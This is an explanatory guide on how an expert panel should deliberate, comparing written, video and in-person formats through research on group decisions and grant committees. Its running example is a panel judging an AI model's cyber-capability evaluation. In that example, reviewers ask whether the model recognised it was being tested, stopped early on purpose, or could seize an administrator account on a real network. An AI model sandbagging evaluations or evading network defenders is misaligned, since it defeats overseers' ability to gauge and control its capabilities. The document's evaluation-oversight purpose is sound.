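The 60% came from the elicitation specialist, who thinks the model would have solved 22 tasks with better tools and no crashes. The 5% came from the network defender, who accepts the estimate of 22 tasks but thinks people watching a real network would catch even a model that can solve that many tidy tasks. None of the developer's five claims covers this point, because the developer only had to argue about what a low score means. The staff add a sixth question for days 8 to 11: if the model can solve more than 20 tasks, how likely is it to get into a well-defended network?

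## Writing or meeting: what controlled comparisons found

The network defender and the elicitation specialist could argue about the new sixth question on a video call or in comments on a shared document over several days. Researchers have compared meetings with discussion by computer since at least the 1980s. Their results are easy to misapply because the "online" groups worked in very different ways from study to study.

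### Four choices hidden in "online"

Davies and Chandler (2011), in *Online Deliberation Design*, list 13 choices that a discussion's designer has to make. The four that matter most here are whether people speak or write, whether they take part at the same time, whether they are in the same place, and whether the others can see who they are.

| Format | Speech or text | Same time | Same place | Names shown |
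|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting in a room | Speech | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Video meeting | Speech | Yes | No | Yes |
| Live chat | Text | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Comments on a shared document | Text | No | No | Usually |
| Delphi round | Text | No | No | No |

Other combinations are possible. Voicemail is speech at different times, and people sitting in one room can type anonymous comments onto a shared screen.

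If an experiment finds that groups in an anonymous live chat make worse decisions than groups meeting in a room, the cause could be the typing, the distance or the anonymity, because the groups differed in all three. Both formats were also live, so the result is not evidence about asynchronous deliberation.

### The older experiments

Baltes, Dickson and colleagues (2002), in *Computer-Mediated Communication and Group Decision Making*, combined the results of earlier experiments and concluded that groups working by computer made less effective decisions than groups meeting face to face. Davies and Chandler add that the difference disappears when the computer groups are anonymous, and that computer groups can take 4 to 10 times as long to finish a task. Many of these groups used live chat, so they had the disadvantages of typing without the extra days to think that make writing attractive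 to a panel.

A second review, *An analysis of communication mode in group support systems research*, covers software that helps groups discuss and decide, and separates the results by type of task and system. The most common result was no difference from face-to-face meetings, while 29.2% of results favoured the software. For asynchronous groups making decisions, that share rose to 46.4%, still less than half. This is mildly encouraging for written deliberation, but the percentages give small and large effects equal weight.

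Face-to-face groups in the same review reached more consensus and took less time. *Experiments in Group Decision Making* (Hiltz, Johnson and Turoff, 1986) had also found that computer groups were less likely to agree, though their decisions were as good as those of face-to-face groups. A review panel can publish a dissent, so it needs less agreement than a jury does. It still needs to leave enough time for the one or two points on which it wants a common position.

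*Group task performance and communication technology*, which followed groups over several weeks, found that the type of task matters too. Face-to-face groups did better than groups communicating by computer at negotiating and at solving problems with a right answer, but no better at generating ideas or making decisions that depended on judgement. Some of the computer groups' poor results came from the medium being new to them, which should be less of a problem for experts who now write to colleagues online every day.

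People are also poor judges of how well their own format worked. Face-to-face groups tended to think more highly of their decisions, even though the most common result was no difference between formats. Davies and Chandler report that computer groups judged their success more accurately in a task that involved ranking equipment for surviving a yachting accident. In Archer's *A comparison of computer conferences with face-to-face meetings*, small groups solved business cases using two kinds of meeting and two kinds of computer conference. Satisfaction varied widely between groups, but the quality of their decisions did not differ significantly. If a convener asks members afterwards whether the format worked, their answers will mostly reflect whether they enjoyed it.

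### A week of writing against two hours in a room

Benbunan-Fich and Hiltz (1997), in *Effects of Asynchronous Learning Networks*, ran one of the few experiments that gave people a realistic amount of time to write. They asked 136 students on a computing course to analyse an ethical case. Some students worked alone and others in teams of four to six. Five teams met for two hours and wrote their report in the room. Five others had a week to discuss the case and write theirs through an online conference. Three judges graded the reports without knowing which format each team had used.

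The teams that met scored an average of 175 out of 300, and the teams that wrote scored 178. The teams that wrote produced longer reports, at 682 words against 405. With only five teams in each format, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference in quality, but there was no sign that a week of discussion produced a better answer than two hours.

Students who worked alone and posted their answers online had the highest average score, 180. Those who worked alone in class averaged 158, a statistically significant difference. *Impacts of Asynchronous Learning Networks on Individual and Group Problem Solving* (Benbunan-Fich), the published version of the experiment, attributes better solutions to the online system, but in the working paper the clear gain is among the students who worked alone. They may have taken more care because classmates would read their answers. Many of the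 online students also came from distance-learning classes, where students tended to be older and have more work experience, so the system may not account for the whole difference. For a review panel, the result is another reason to get each member's written analysis before any discussion.

The students much preferred meeting. On a scale from 8 to 40, they rated the quality of discussion at 34.7 when they met in person and 27.6 online. The online teams had to wait for teammates to log in, and the software had no tools for writing a document together. Shared documents have since solved the second problem, but people still have to wait for their colleagues.

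*A comparative content analysis of face-to-face vs. asynchronous group decision making* (Benbunan-Fich, Hiltz and Turoff, 2002) examined what groups discussed while solving a case. The asynchronous groups had broader discussions and submitted more complete reports. The face-to-face groups worked through the questions in order, while the asynchronous groups concentrated on their general disagreements. Both kinds of group omitted from their reports about 15% of the issues they had discussed. At that rate, if the example panel raised 40 issues, its report would omit six, possibly including the crashed tools. Writing everything down does not prevent this, because somebody still has to carry each issue into the report. The panel's staff can keep a numbered list of issues and record beside each one where the draft addresses it or why the panel dropped it.

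### What changes when only the timing changes

The student teams that wrote for a week differed from the others in almost everything except the case. Davies and Chandler describe a fairer test of timing, a controlled comparison in which everyone wrote about global warming and stem cells, some in a live forum and some in one open for 24 hours. Participation was more equal in the 24-hour forum, but its members interacted less, repeating points and stating positions instead of answering each other.

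Three forums run by the Dutch city of Hoogeveen in 2001 and 2002 fit this pattern. Posts averaged 179 words in the asynchronous forum and 30 and 46 words in the two live ones. Mutual understanding was modestly better in the live forums, while the asynchronous forum had more replies and more verbal attacks. Different people may have chosen different forums, so these differences may not be due to timing.

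Both cases suggest that people deliberating in writing tend to drift into writing separate essays. On the example panel, the network defender might write 600 careful words about monitoring and the elicitation specialist 600 about tools, without either addressing the other's main point. It helps if members state the claim they are answering in one sentence before they reply, and the person who made the claim confirms or corrects that sentence.

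### Experts who judged the same evidence remotely

Most of this research used students or members of the public. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) reports a comparison using retina specialists, who are closer to the members of a review panel. Five panels of three specialists graded the same 499 eye photographs for signs of diabetic damage. One panel settled its disagreements in person. The other four used an online tool that passed each disputed image from one specialist to the next until they agreed, so they didn't need to be online at the same time.

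The remote panels' grades agreed closely with those of the panel that met. Weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was between 0.92 and 0.96. The RAND panels described earlier reached only 0.36 with each other, although the figures aren't strictly comparable.

Two of the remote panels also used a rubric covering specific features of each image, and they settled disputes in fewer rounds. The transcript analyst and the test engineer could do the same for the 32 failed tasks. Each would record, for every task, whether a tool crashed, whether the model mentioned being tested, and whether the model stopped with time left. They would then argue only about the entries that differ.

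The same success is unlikely on the sixth question. The specialists all graded the same image on an established scale of severity, but no such scale exists for how well a model's score on tidy tasks carries over to a real network. Agreement between the remote reviewers and the in-person panel also doesn't prove that either was right. The experiment supports remote written review for narrow questions about evidence that everyone can open, which make up perhaps half of the panel's work.

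### Who takes part

In theory, writing should give quiet members a better chance to contribute. Showers, Tindall and Davies (2015), in *Equality of Participation*, tested this with data from a US experiment on health policy. The organisers randomly assigned 1,774 people to one of four kinds of discussion or to reading alone. The question was whether patients and doctors should be free to make any health decision regardless of the evidence, or whether society should set some limits.

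In the first format, 24 groups of about 12 people met once for two hours. In the second, 24 groups met twice and could use an online message board during the week in between. Another 24 groups talked over the internet in four weekly sessions, and four larger groups met for two and a half days.

The researchers measured how evenly people contributed with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and 1 when one person does all the talking. Among people who used the message board, the index was 0.47 for words written there and 0.35 for words spoken in their meetings. On a panel of nine, 0.47 could mean that the three most active members write 64% of the words, and 0.35 could mean that they speak 56%. Participation on the message board was far more unequal when the count included people who could have posted but didn't.

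This result may not conflict with the more equal participation in the 24-hour forum, because the experimenters compared that forum with live chat, while Showers and colleagues compared their message board with meetings led by a facilitator. Their message board was also optional and mainly for answering questions. An expert panel can make writing part of the job by requiring every member to write an entry on each disputed claim.

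The live internet sessions, where people spoke, had an index of 0.44, within the range of the three kinds of in-person meeting. Women who posted on the message board contributed about as much as men did there, but less than men when the same groups met. Black participants contributed less online than in person, and white participants contributed more, even after adjusting for age and education. The online formats had little or no facilitation, which may partly explain this.

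Larger groups were more unequal than smaller ones in two of the three in-person formats, but not online. A panel of 20 would therefore probably gain more from writing than a panel of nine.

### Disagreement in live chat

*Context and Medium Matter* (Stromer-Galley, Bryant and Bimber, 2015) found that arguments were fiercer in person than online, contrary to what people often expect. The researchers randomly assigned 70 students to groups of seven, half in a meeting room and half in live chat, to discuss clean air policy and police searches. They then closely read the records of four groups of each kind.

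The chat groups disagreed less often and less bluntly than the face-to-face groups, although they swore more. The two most argumentative face-to-face groups produced 40 and 18 blunt disagreements, while no chat group produced more than 14. Disagreements in chat also ended sooner, usually without a resolution. One chat group was discussing three topics at once when a student typed "I don't think that's true". It was hard to tell which statement he meant, and nobody asked him. Another group used 28% of its turns to vote, which showed who disagreed but largely replaced discussion of why.

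The groups did not have to reach a decision, and the study covers only eight transcripts, so it can't show that disagreement improved anyone's judgment. But a review panel has the most to lose when everyone overlooks an objection. If the transcript analyst says the model may have recognised the test, and three messages about computing costs arrive before anyone answers, the panel may never return to the point. The researchers caution that message boards may work differently, because readers have time to go back. They advise choosing face-to-face discussion over live chat, which is sensible for a panel. Chat is best kept for practical matters, such as finding a missing file.

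### Meeting by video

People in a video meeting still speak in real time and are identified by name, as they would be in a room, and only the place differs. The newer evidence, though thin, suggests that little is lost by meeting this way. *Assessing the Quality of Community Jury Deliberations* (Abukmail, Dennison and colleagues, 2025) compared two juries that met by video, totalling 15 people, with one jury of nine that met in person in Cambridge, England. The jurors heard experts on new approaches to cancer screening and then deliberated without a facilitator.

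The researchers rated the video juries higher on five of six goals, such as considering other people's views and giving reasons. The in-person jury did worse mainly because one person kept interrupting, which could have happened in any format. With only one in-person jury, nobody can separate the effect of meeting in person from the effect of that person. The video juries also spread their work over two days, and jurors joined whichever jury they were free to attend.

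A committee at the University of California, Los Angeles, that selects patients for heart transplants moved its meetings from in person to video in March 2020. Shan, Chandra and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Transitioning From In-Person to Virtual Heart Transplantation Selection Committee*, followed 46 patients across the change. The committee eventually approved 12 of the 22 patients it first considered in person and 16 of the 24 it first considered by video. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers calculated that a proper test would need 275 patients in each group, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

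Members of the committee found video acceptable, but 58% named communication as one of its drawbacks, and 54% preferred to meet in person. The advantage of video they listed most often was multitasking, which should worry a convener because members who are answering email are not weighing the evidence. Danton and Bushnell (2023), in *Zoom and its Discontents*, reviewed similar meetings in children's heart care and found that better attendance may come with offsetting losses. In *Exploring virtual funding committee practices*, a participant in a virtual funding committee reported that quiet members can also find it harder to break into the discussion.

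A panel of nine people at five institutions has a strong practical reason to meet by video. A two-hour meeting in another city could take each member a day of travel, or nine of the panel's 135 person-days. The evidence above is too weak to justify the trip, unless members are travelling to the developer's reading room anyway.

### Why the medium makes a difference

In a meeting of nine members, eight have to wait while one speaks. Some forget their point, and others drop it because the conversation has moved on. When members write, all nine can work at once. Davies and Chandler also report that people generally produce more by speaking than by writing, while good readers take in more by reading than by listening. A member who finds typing slow can therefore dictate a comment, check the transcript and post it as text.

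Writing also gives members time to open the evidence file before they answer. *Displaying Asynchronous Reactions to a Document* (2013) lists reflection, revision and looking things up among the advantages of writing. If the statistician doubts that a tool crashed in nine runs, they can check the logs in a few minutes. In a meeting, they would have to interrupt everyone or leave the number unchecked.

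Text removes some signs of status, such as a confident voice, but names can still reveal it. In both the live and the asynchronous forums in Hoogeveen, people got special treatment because of their status. Hiding names can help people speak up. After a company ended anonymous posting on its internal forum, employees posted less, wrote shorter messages and drew fewer replies. But anonymous groups tend to be less satisfied, and panel members sometimes need to know who is speaking. For example, a comment about network monitoring deserves more weight if the writer does that work for a living. The example panel therefore hides names when it shares probabilities and shows names beside comments on the evidence.

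Misunderstandings take much longer to repair in writing. A speaker who sees a puzzled face can rephrase within seconds, but a writer may not learn of the confusion until the next day. If the panel sets two deadlines a day for replies, a misunderstanding that takes four messages to clear up uses two of its four days of deliberation. Tone adds to the problem. In a study described by Davies and Chandler, people who wrote comments on a colleague's manuscript were more often blunt or nearly hostile, while those who spoke softened their criticism. The commenters preferred text for spelling and grammar, and speech for telling the colleague that a passage had missed the main point.

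Slow replies also encourage people to drop out. If each of the nine members has a 90% chance of reading the discussion on a given day, independently of the others, all nine will read it on only 39% of days (0.9⁹). On the other days, those who have read it must wait or go ahead without the rest. Benbunan-Fich and Hiltz cite earlier work suggesting that members under a deadline may accept the first proposal, even if they disagree with it, just to finish. A panel that treats silence as consent could mistake such acceptance for agreement, so every member should have to write at least "agree", "disagree" or "haven't read it yet".

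Finally, a written disagreement can end without a reply. *Distributed Group Support Systems* describes how asynchronous groups tend to write long entries and discuss many topics at once. Nobody has to answer any particular point, whereas an unanswered question in a meeting at least causes an awkward pause. A panel that deliberates in writing therefore needs a separate thread for each disagreement and a staff member who closes each thread only when both sides have stated their current positions.

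### Which medium for which task

The evidence is too uneven to rank the formats overall. It is more useful for choosing a format for a particular task, although for some tasks the recommendation is based mainly on the reasons just described.

| Task | Suggested medium | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | Separate written review, then comments on a shared file | Moderate for narrow questions: remote specialists matched a panel that met, and student groups covered more issues in writing. Weak for complex arguments. |
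| Clarifying facts | Written questions and answers, with a short call if the second answer is still unclear | Weak: mostly reasoning from how people check sources and repair misunderstandings. |
| Resolving disagreement | A live spoken discussion, after both sides have written down their positions | Moderate that meetings produce more agreement. Weak that the agreement is more accurate. |
| Deciding under a deadline | A short live meeting about a written draft | Moderate that meetings are faster. Weak that the decisions are better. |

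A panel in one building can meet in person for a live discussion. The table would change more if members worked in distant time zones. A call at 7 a.m. in California starts at 3 p.m. in London and at 10 or 11 p.m. in Singapore, so a panel with members in all three places may do better to hold two smaller calls and circulate notes.

### A mixed format for the example panel

The nine members combine writing and discussion within the 15-day schedule set out earlier. They work in writing when they need to read, check or commit to a view, and talk when they need to agree on what words mean or find out why they disagree.

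| Working day | Format | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two-hour video meeting | Agree the reading of the threshold and the five claims |
| 2–6 | Writing, with some interviews | Comment on the evidence claim by claim, and log questions and answers |
| 7 | Writing alone | Record separate judgements |
| 8 | Writing | Answer the sixth question, and give the best reason against one's own view |
| 9 | Writing, with replies due at noon and 5 p.m. | Answer the other side, while staff separate facts to check from differences of judgement |
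| 10 | Two-hour video meeting | Discuss the two or three disagreements that matter most |
| 11 | Writing, with an hour reserved for a call | Check facts that came up in the meeting |
| 12 | Shared draft, one-hour video meeting, then writing alone | Comment on the draft, settle its wording and record final judgements |
| 13 | Writing | Respond to the developer's factual corrections and proposed redactions |
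| 14 | Writing, with a short call if needed | Settle redactions and dissents |
| 15 | No discussion | Staff deliver the report |

The three scheduled meetings take five hours per member, or 45 person-hours. At eight hours a day, that is about 4% of the panel's time. The first meeting is worth the time because a misunderstanding about the threshold on day 1 would affect everything members write afterwards. The meeting on day 10 comes after two days of writing, so members can spend it on the points they could not settle in writing.

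On day 8, the network defender writes that staff watching a real network would catch the model. The elicitation specialist replies on day 9 with figures on how quickly the model finishes its tasks. The defender answers that speed makes an intruder easier to notice, and each thinks the other has missed the point.

On the call they find the problem within a few minutes. The defender means that staff would notice the intrusion and remove the model. But under the reading the panel agreed on day 1, the model crosses the threshold once it takes over an administrator's account, even if staff remove it an hour later. They actually disagree about whether staff would react before that takeover. The transcript analyst can look up how long the model took in the tasks it solved, and the defender can find records of how quickly monitoring teams respond. Both post their findings by noon on day 11, and the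 panel uses its reserved hour only if the two sets of times overlap.

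## What happened when working committees replaced meetings

Most people in those experiments had little at stake. Grant committees decide which researchers get money, and some have replaced their meetings with written discussion or calls. Their members, like the nine on the example panel, are experts who read long technical documents against a deadline. But a grant committee ranks many applications, while the example panel judges one claim.

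### Canada's online grant reviews

The Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR) invests about 1 billion Canadian dollars a year. Until 2014 its main programme relied on standing committees, and most reviewers travelled to Ottawa to discuss applications in person. In a 2010 poll, most reviewers had no complaint about the system's fairness, but 58% of applicants and grant holders were dissatisfied with the consistency of its judgements, according to CIHR's overview of the reforms (2016).

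For its new Project Grants, CIHR dropped the standing committees and chose about four reviewers for each application. Each reviewer worked remotely on about ten applications. Reviewers posted preliminary reviews, read the other reviews of the same application, and could discuss it online at different times while "virtual chairs" monitored them. Each reviewer then ranked the applications they had reviewed, and CIHR merged the rankings into one list. A much smaller group made a final assessment.

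CIHR estimated that the average reviewer's work fell from 30.3 hours to 15.1 under the new system. The 15.1-hour total is hard to reconcile with its estimate of 4.9 hours per application, or 49 hours for ten, so the size of the saving is uncertain. Reviewers may also have saved time by taking less care.

Of the 724 reviewers who responded to CIHR's survey on the spring 2016 round, 90% said they had read the other reviewers' preliminary reviews, according to Prairie Research Associates' *Technical Report on Feedback on Peer Review Quality Surveys* (2016). That is high participation, but only 44% of reviewers answered the survey, and reading a review is much easier than discussing it.

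Committees often had little to discuss because many reviewers posted too close to the deadline for colleagues to respond, and some posted nothing. Among the virtual chairs who had read the preliminary reviews, 39% said that at least half were unsatisfactory, most often because reviewers gave too little detail to support their ratings. Among applicants, 55% disagreed that the comments they received matched the ratings. Disappointment explains some of this, since the figure was 66% among those who did not win a grant and 17% among those who did. The chairs' criticism is more worrying because they had no such reason to complain.

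The surveys went out while researchers were protesting the loss of face-to-face meetings. On 27 June 2016, they addressed an open letter to Canada's health minister because they wanted CIHR to bring the meetings back. More than 1,300 people signed it, according to Akst, in *Open Letter Leads to Peer Review Changes*. That November, CIHR (2016) reported that one of its own institutes had consulted 31 people and heard five main complaints: the rating scale (nine grades, from O++ down to P) was unfamiliar, online reviewers were not accountable, face-to-face meetings had ended, the application forms had changed, and CIHR had matched reviewers poorly to applications.

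On 13 July, CIHR's president, Alain Beaudet, met about 50 scientists for a day and agreed to a hybrid. Reviewers would still write their first reviews remotely, and the top 40% of applications would then go to panels that met in person. After the meeting, CIHR gave up on written debate, announcing that "virtual discussions will no longer be needed".

### What the medium caused in Canada

A seven-member international panel later judged the original design less harshly than the protesters had. It concluded in *International Peer Review Expert Panel report* (Gluckman, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) that the intent was sound but that CIHR had failed to implement it. CIHR had relied on an algorithm to match reviewers with applications without piloting it effectively, and had launched two grant programmes at once on a budget that had been flat since 2010. The panel thought the benefits of face-to-face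 review were overstated and that funders could hold reviewers accountable in other ways, such as letting applicants reply to reviews.

Jim Woodgett, a prominent critic of the reform, had argued the previous summer that meetings mattered more than this, because reviewers who might have to defend a review in front of colleagues are "far more likely to do a responsible job" (The Varsity, *Changes to CIHR grant applications leave researchers searching for answers*, 2016). Woodgett called the lack of accountability one of the biggest flaws in the online process.

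The complaints had different causes, and the medium can explain only some of them.

| Complaint | Other changes at the same time | Likely role of the medium |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers lacked the right expertise | New matching algorithm, no standing committees | Small |
| Ratings were hard to interpret | New scale, and ranking instead of scoring | Small, though a meeting would have let reviewers ask each other what a grade meant |
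| Comments were thin | New forms, and ten applications as main reviewer instead of three | Substantial, because nobody had to defend a review aloud |
| Reviews came late or not at all | More applications than CIHR had planned for | Substantial, because there was no meeting to prepare for |
| Good applications got no money | Flat budget | None |

The last column is a judgement, because CIHR did not keep any meetings running with the new algorithm, scale and forms for comparison. Woodgett's argument is still fairly strong despite the panel's criticism. It depends on reviewers expecting to explain themselves to colleagues, which they can also do on a call. The example panel's staff can use this by waiting until the end of day 9 to announce which disagreements the day 10 meeting will cover, so that every member has to be ready to defend every rating.

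Gluckman and colleagues used a mixed format. They received about 1,000 pages of briefing papers over several months, then met in Ottawa for three days to question people and draft their report.

### London's virtual committees

An earlier British experiment makes it easier to isolate the effect of working online, because the organisers chose largely at random which groups would do so. *Social richness, socio-technical tension and the virtual commissioning of NHS research* (Morgan, McCourt and Youll, 2007) describes six groups that the Department of Health set up around 2000 to commission research on Londoners' health. Three worked asynchronously through a website and three met in person. One of the online groups was a pilot and was not part of the random allocation.

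Each group chose research topics in one phase and research proposals in another. For each phase, the groups that met had a three-hour meeting and the online groups had 19 days. In the first phase, online members proposed topics for two days and discussed them for a week. The chair then took a day to summarise the discussion, and members had four days to vote anonymously. Staff wrote short descriptions of the chosen topics, and members spent the last three days commenting on them.

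In one online group, 6 of the 10 members contributed to the discussion. In the other, 9 of 13 contributed in the first phase and 8 in the second. Some of them posted everything on a single day, which left little opportunity for discussion. At these rates, three or four of the example panel's nine members would not contribute.

The medium doesn't explain all of this silence. In *Evaluation of a 'virtual' approach to commissioning health research*, McCourt, Morgan and Youll (2006) found that participation in the first phase varied more between groups using the same format than between the two formats. Members who met in person also felt they were working as individuals. They had too little time for detail, and academics increasingly led the discussion as it turned to technical questions.

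But silence was harder to interpret online. One member asked, "is anyone out there?" Some active members held back because they feared they were dominating the discussion, although their colleagues did not see them that way. One chair arranged an extra in-person meeting between the two phases.

The website let some people take part who otherwise could not have, such as a practitioner with fixed clinic hours. The most active member of one online group had no computer and used one at a public library. Another member, who had a disability, valued being able to work from home but gradually stopped contributing, partly because nobody responded.

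McCourt and colleagues saw no sign that either format took more of members' time overall. The online members spread their time over more days, and some used the gaps to look up background material. The online groups needed a website, training and technical support, while the in-person groups needed rooms, travel and someone to arrange the meetings. The researchers published no cost totals, so it isn't clear which format was cheaper.

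Members were confident in their decisions in both formats, and the researchers found no sign that the other format would have led to different ones. This is weak evidence, because the groups worked on different subjects and nobody gave the same proposals to both kinds of group. The online groups left a clearer record, with a vote and a full transcript, whereas members of groups that held meetings often found it hard to say exactly how they had reached a decision.

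The government withdrew the programme's funding in September 2001, when only one of the two randomly assigned online groups had finished both phases. The experiment shows that a committee can do this kind of work in writing, but it is too small to show whether working in writing makes the results better or worse.

### Grant panels by telephone and video

Panels that meet by telephone can still discuss applications live, without travelling. The American Institute of Biological Sciences, which runs grant reviews for other funders, moved one federal programme from in-person meetings to telephone calls in 2011. In *Teleconference versus Face-to-Face Scientific Peer Review of Grant Application*, Gallo, Carpenter and Glisson (2013) compared about 1,600 applications from the two years before and the two years after the change. Panels of 7 to 12 experts scored each application from 1 (best) to 5.

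| | In person, 2009 | In person, 2010 | Telephone, 2011 | Telephone, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 669 | 291 | 347 | 297 |
| Average score | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Average standard deviation of members' scores for one application | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Minutes of discussion per application | 23 | 29 | 19 | 22 |

Scores barely changed, and panel members agreed with each other about as much as before, but discussions got shorter. They averaged about 25 minutes in person and 20 by telephone, weighting each year by its number of panels. Two small video panels took 15 and 17 minutes per application. Gallo and colleagues suggest that people on a call stay closer to the task, while people in a hotel meeting room have less reason to hurry. But workloads also differed between years, and the funder screened out weaker proposals in advance in 2010 and 2012, so the change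 of format may not explain the whole difference.

Shorter discussions could also mean that people paid less attention. Carpenter, Sullivan and colleagues (2015), in *A retrospective analysis of the effect of discussion*, looked at how far scores moved during discussion. *What makes an effective grants peer reviewer?* reports that they found a small difference between the settings and suggested that telephone reviewers may have been "slightly less engaged". The practical effect was probably small, since Gluckman and colleagues note that discussion of any kind changes the funding decision for only about 10% of applications.

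Reviewers are fairly comfortable meeting remotely. In *Exploring virtual funding committee practices*, 37 of 50 survey respondents thought an online committee could achieve the same outcome as an in-person one.

### How little separate panels agree

Members in the telephone study gave their scores after hearing each other, so their high agreement doesn't show that a different panel would have reached the same result.

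Pier, Raclaw and colleagues tested this directly in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’* (2017). They recruited 42 experienced US National Institutes of Health reviewers and divided them into four panels, three meeting in person and one by video. The panels drew on the same pool of 25 real cancer research applications and followed the agency's usual procedure. Three panel members read each application closely and scored it from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications.

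The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Scores with an alpha below 0.67 are usually too unreliable to support even tentative conclusions.

| Scores | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
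| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

After discussion, the members of each panel agreed more with one another, but the panels differed more from each other, as in RAND's experiment with four online panels. The agency's rules slightly inflate the agreement within panels, because they expect the other members to score within the range that the three assigned reviewers announce. The comparison between panels is also weak, since only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel. Even on a generous reading, though, discussion did not bring the panels closer to agreement with each other.

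One application, which the researchers call Molloy, shows how this can happen. The assigned reviewers in two panels both started with an average score of 3.0. In one panel, the discussion raised serious concerns and all three reviewers announced a 4. The chair remarked that 4 was a very high score for an application with such problems, and within moments all three had changed to 5. The remark expressed a view of what a 4 should mean and added no new facts about the application. The other panel finished at 3.0.

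Members challenged each other's scores 14 times across the three panels that met in person and once in the video panel. The video panel was smaller and discussed fewer applications, which may explain the difference, though meeting by video might also make discussion safer or less thorough.

Separate reviewers often disagree a lot even before they talk. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites two studies that put the reliability of a single reviewer's rating at only about 0.2, and two that found more agreement, with a reliability of 0.80 in one of them. This reliability, r, is roughly the correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same set of proposals. If n reviewers rate separately, the reliability of their average is

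nr/(1 + (n − 1)r).

With r at 0.2, three reviewers have a reliability of 0.43 and nine have 0.69. Reaching 0.80 would take 16 reviewers. A high r is desirable here because it measures agreement about which proposals are better, whereas the correlation ρ used earlier measures errors that members share. The formula no longer applies once reviewers have talked to each other, because their ratings are no longer independent.

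Choosing more experienced reviewers probably won't solve the problem of disagreement. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It examined reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity, among other factors, and most had only small effects on disagreement.

The example panel doesn't have the resources for a second panel to check its conclusion. It can get a rough check with little work by asking its outside adviser, the former engineer, to rate the five claims from the same evidence without joining the discussion. If the panel's final ratings are far from the adviser's, its members should be able to name the fact or argument that moved them.

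The four US panels also disagreed about which applications deserved discussion, and only two applications came up in all four. Canada's rule of discussing the top 40% has the same weakness. The example panel's staff should therefore not choose the topics for day 10 from the ratings alone. They should add any unanswered objection, even if eight of the nine members rated the claim similarly.

### Warning signs a panel can count

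CIHR learned how bad many of its reviews were from surveys it sent after reviewers had finished. Staff could have counted many of the problems as they happened. None of the studies tested whether such counts improve decisions, so the limits below are only a reasonable starting point.

| Warning sign | Earlier case | Limit for the example panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members silent by the midpoint | 4 of 10 members never joined one of London's online discussions | No entry by the end of day 4, or none in the deliberation by the end of day 9 |
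| Late ratings | Canadian reviewers posted at the deadline or not at all | Any form missing at the deadline on day 7 |
| Unanswered questions | London members could not tell why nobody had replied | Two days while members read the evidence, one day during deliberation |
| Ratings changed without a reason | Three US reviewers moved from 4 to 5 after a remark about the scale | Any change on day 12 with no fact or argument beside it |

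A two-day limit for a question is sensible in a process that lasts several weeks, but too long for the example panel's four days of deliberation. A late form also holds up the other eight members.

Each sign can be a false alarm. A silent member may agree, which is why the panel asks members to write something even if it is only that they agree. A member may change a rating because they had misread the question, but they can say so in one sentence. Members who know that the staff count entries may post filler, so the staff should count only entries that address a particular claim or answer a particular question.

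At the end of day 4, the example panel's count shows two problems. The safety-case specialist has written nothing, and the intrusion specialist has left two questions about task difficulty unanswered since day 2. A staff member phones both. The safety-case specialist had planned to finish reading the evidence for all five claims before commenting, but agrees to post notes on the first two that evening. The intrusion specialist never saw the questions, because the secure system doesn't send email alerts. From day 5, the staff email each member a daily count of the questions waiting for them, with no confidential details.

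## Chairing the panel

When the nine members meet by video on day 10, they have two hours for the disagreements they could not settle in writing. The chair decides what they discuss first, who speaks and when to move on.

A panel of experts may not need someone in charge. In *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan (2008) had 252 students set interest rates for a simulated economy, first alone and then in groups of four or eight. In about half of the 42 sessions, the student with the best individual score led the group. Groups with a leader did no better. After adjusting for members' ability, they scored 0.2 points lower on a 100-point scale, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. But *A Field Experiment on Leadership and Team Performance*, by Englmaier, Grimm and colleagues, found that among more than 280 teams, those encouraged to choose a leader were more likely to finish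 a complex task.

The difference may come from how the leaders were chosen and what they did. Blinder and Morgan's leaders reported the group's decision and broke ties, which were rare. They were chosen for their skill at the task, which doesn't mean they were good at running a discussion. The teams in the field experiment chose their own leaders. A convener should therefore choose a chair who is good at running discussions and give that person specific duties.

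Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2020), in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, surveyed 671 recent grant reviewers. While 68% found their last chair very or extremely useful in guiding the discussion, nearly a third did not. Only 9% of the invited scientists responded, so the true share could be quite different.

### The chair's work in order

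On day 1 the chair gets the members to agree on how long each person may speak, who attends when the developer answers questions, and how the panel will handle a deadlock. The chair fills in the same form as everyone else on day 7, but is the only member who must wait to give an opinion on a claim until the other eight have explained theirs.

Anderson and Balzer (1991), in *The Effects of Timing of Leaders' Opinions on Problem-Solving Groups*, tested this kind of restraint with 19 teams of university residence staff. They randomly assigned leaders either to state an opinion as soon as the team had heard the problem or to wait until later in the discussion. Teams whose leaders waited produced more solutions, and their solutions were rated more feasible. The sample is small, and a review panel mostly judges a claim rather than inventing solutions. But the panel still needs a full list of possible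 explanations for a score of 8 out of 40, and a chair who favours one early could cut that list short.

The chair then opens with the widest disagreement, even if it concerns the last claim on the list, because groups tend to start with what everyone already knows. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996), in *Diagnosing groups*, gave teams of three physicians two invented cases to diagnose, with some facts known to all three and others to only one. The teams brought up the shared facts earlier and more often. A panel that starts at claim 1 and runs out of time at claim 4 may therefore not hear the facts that only one member knows.

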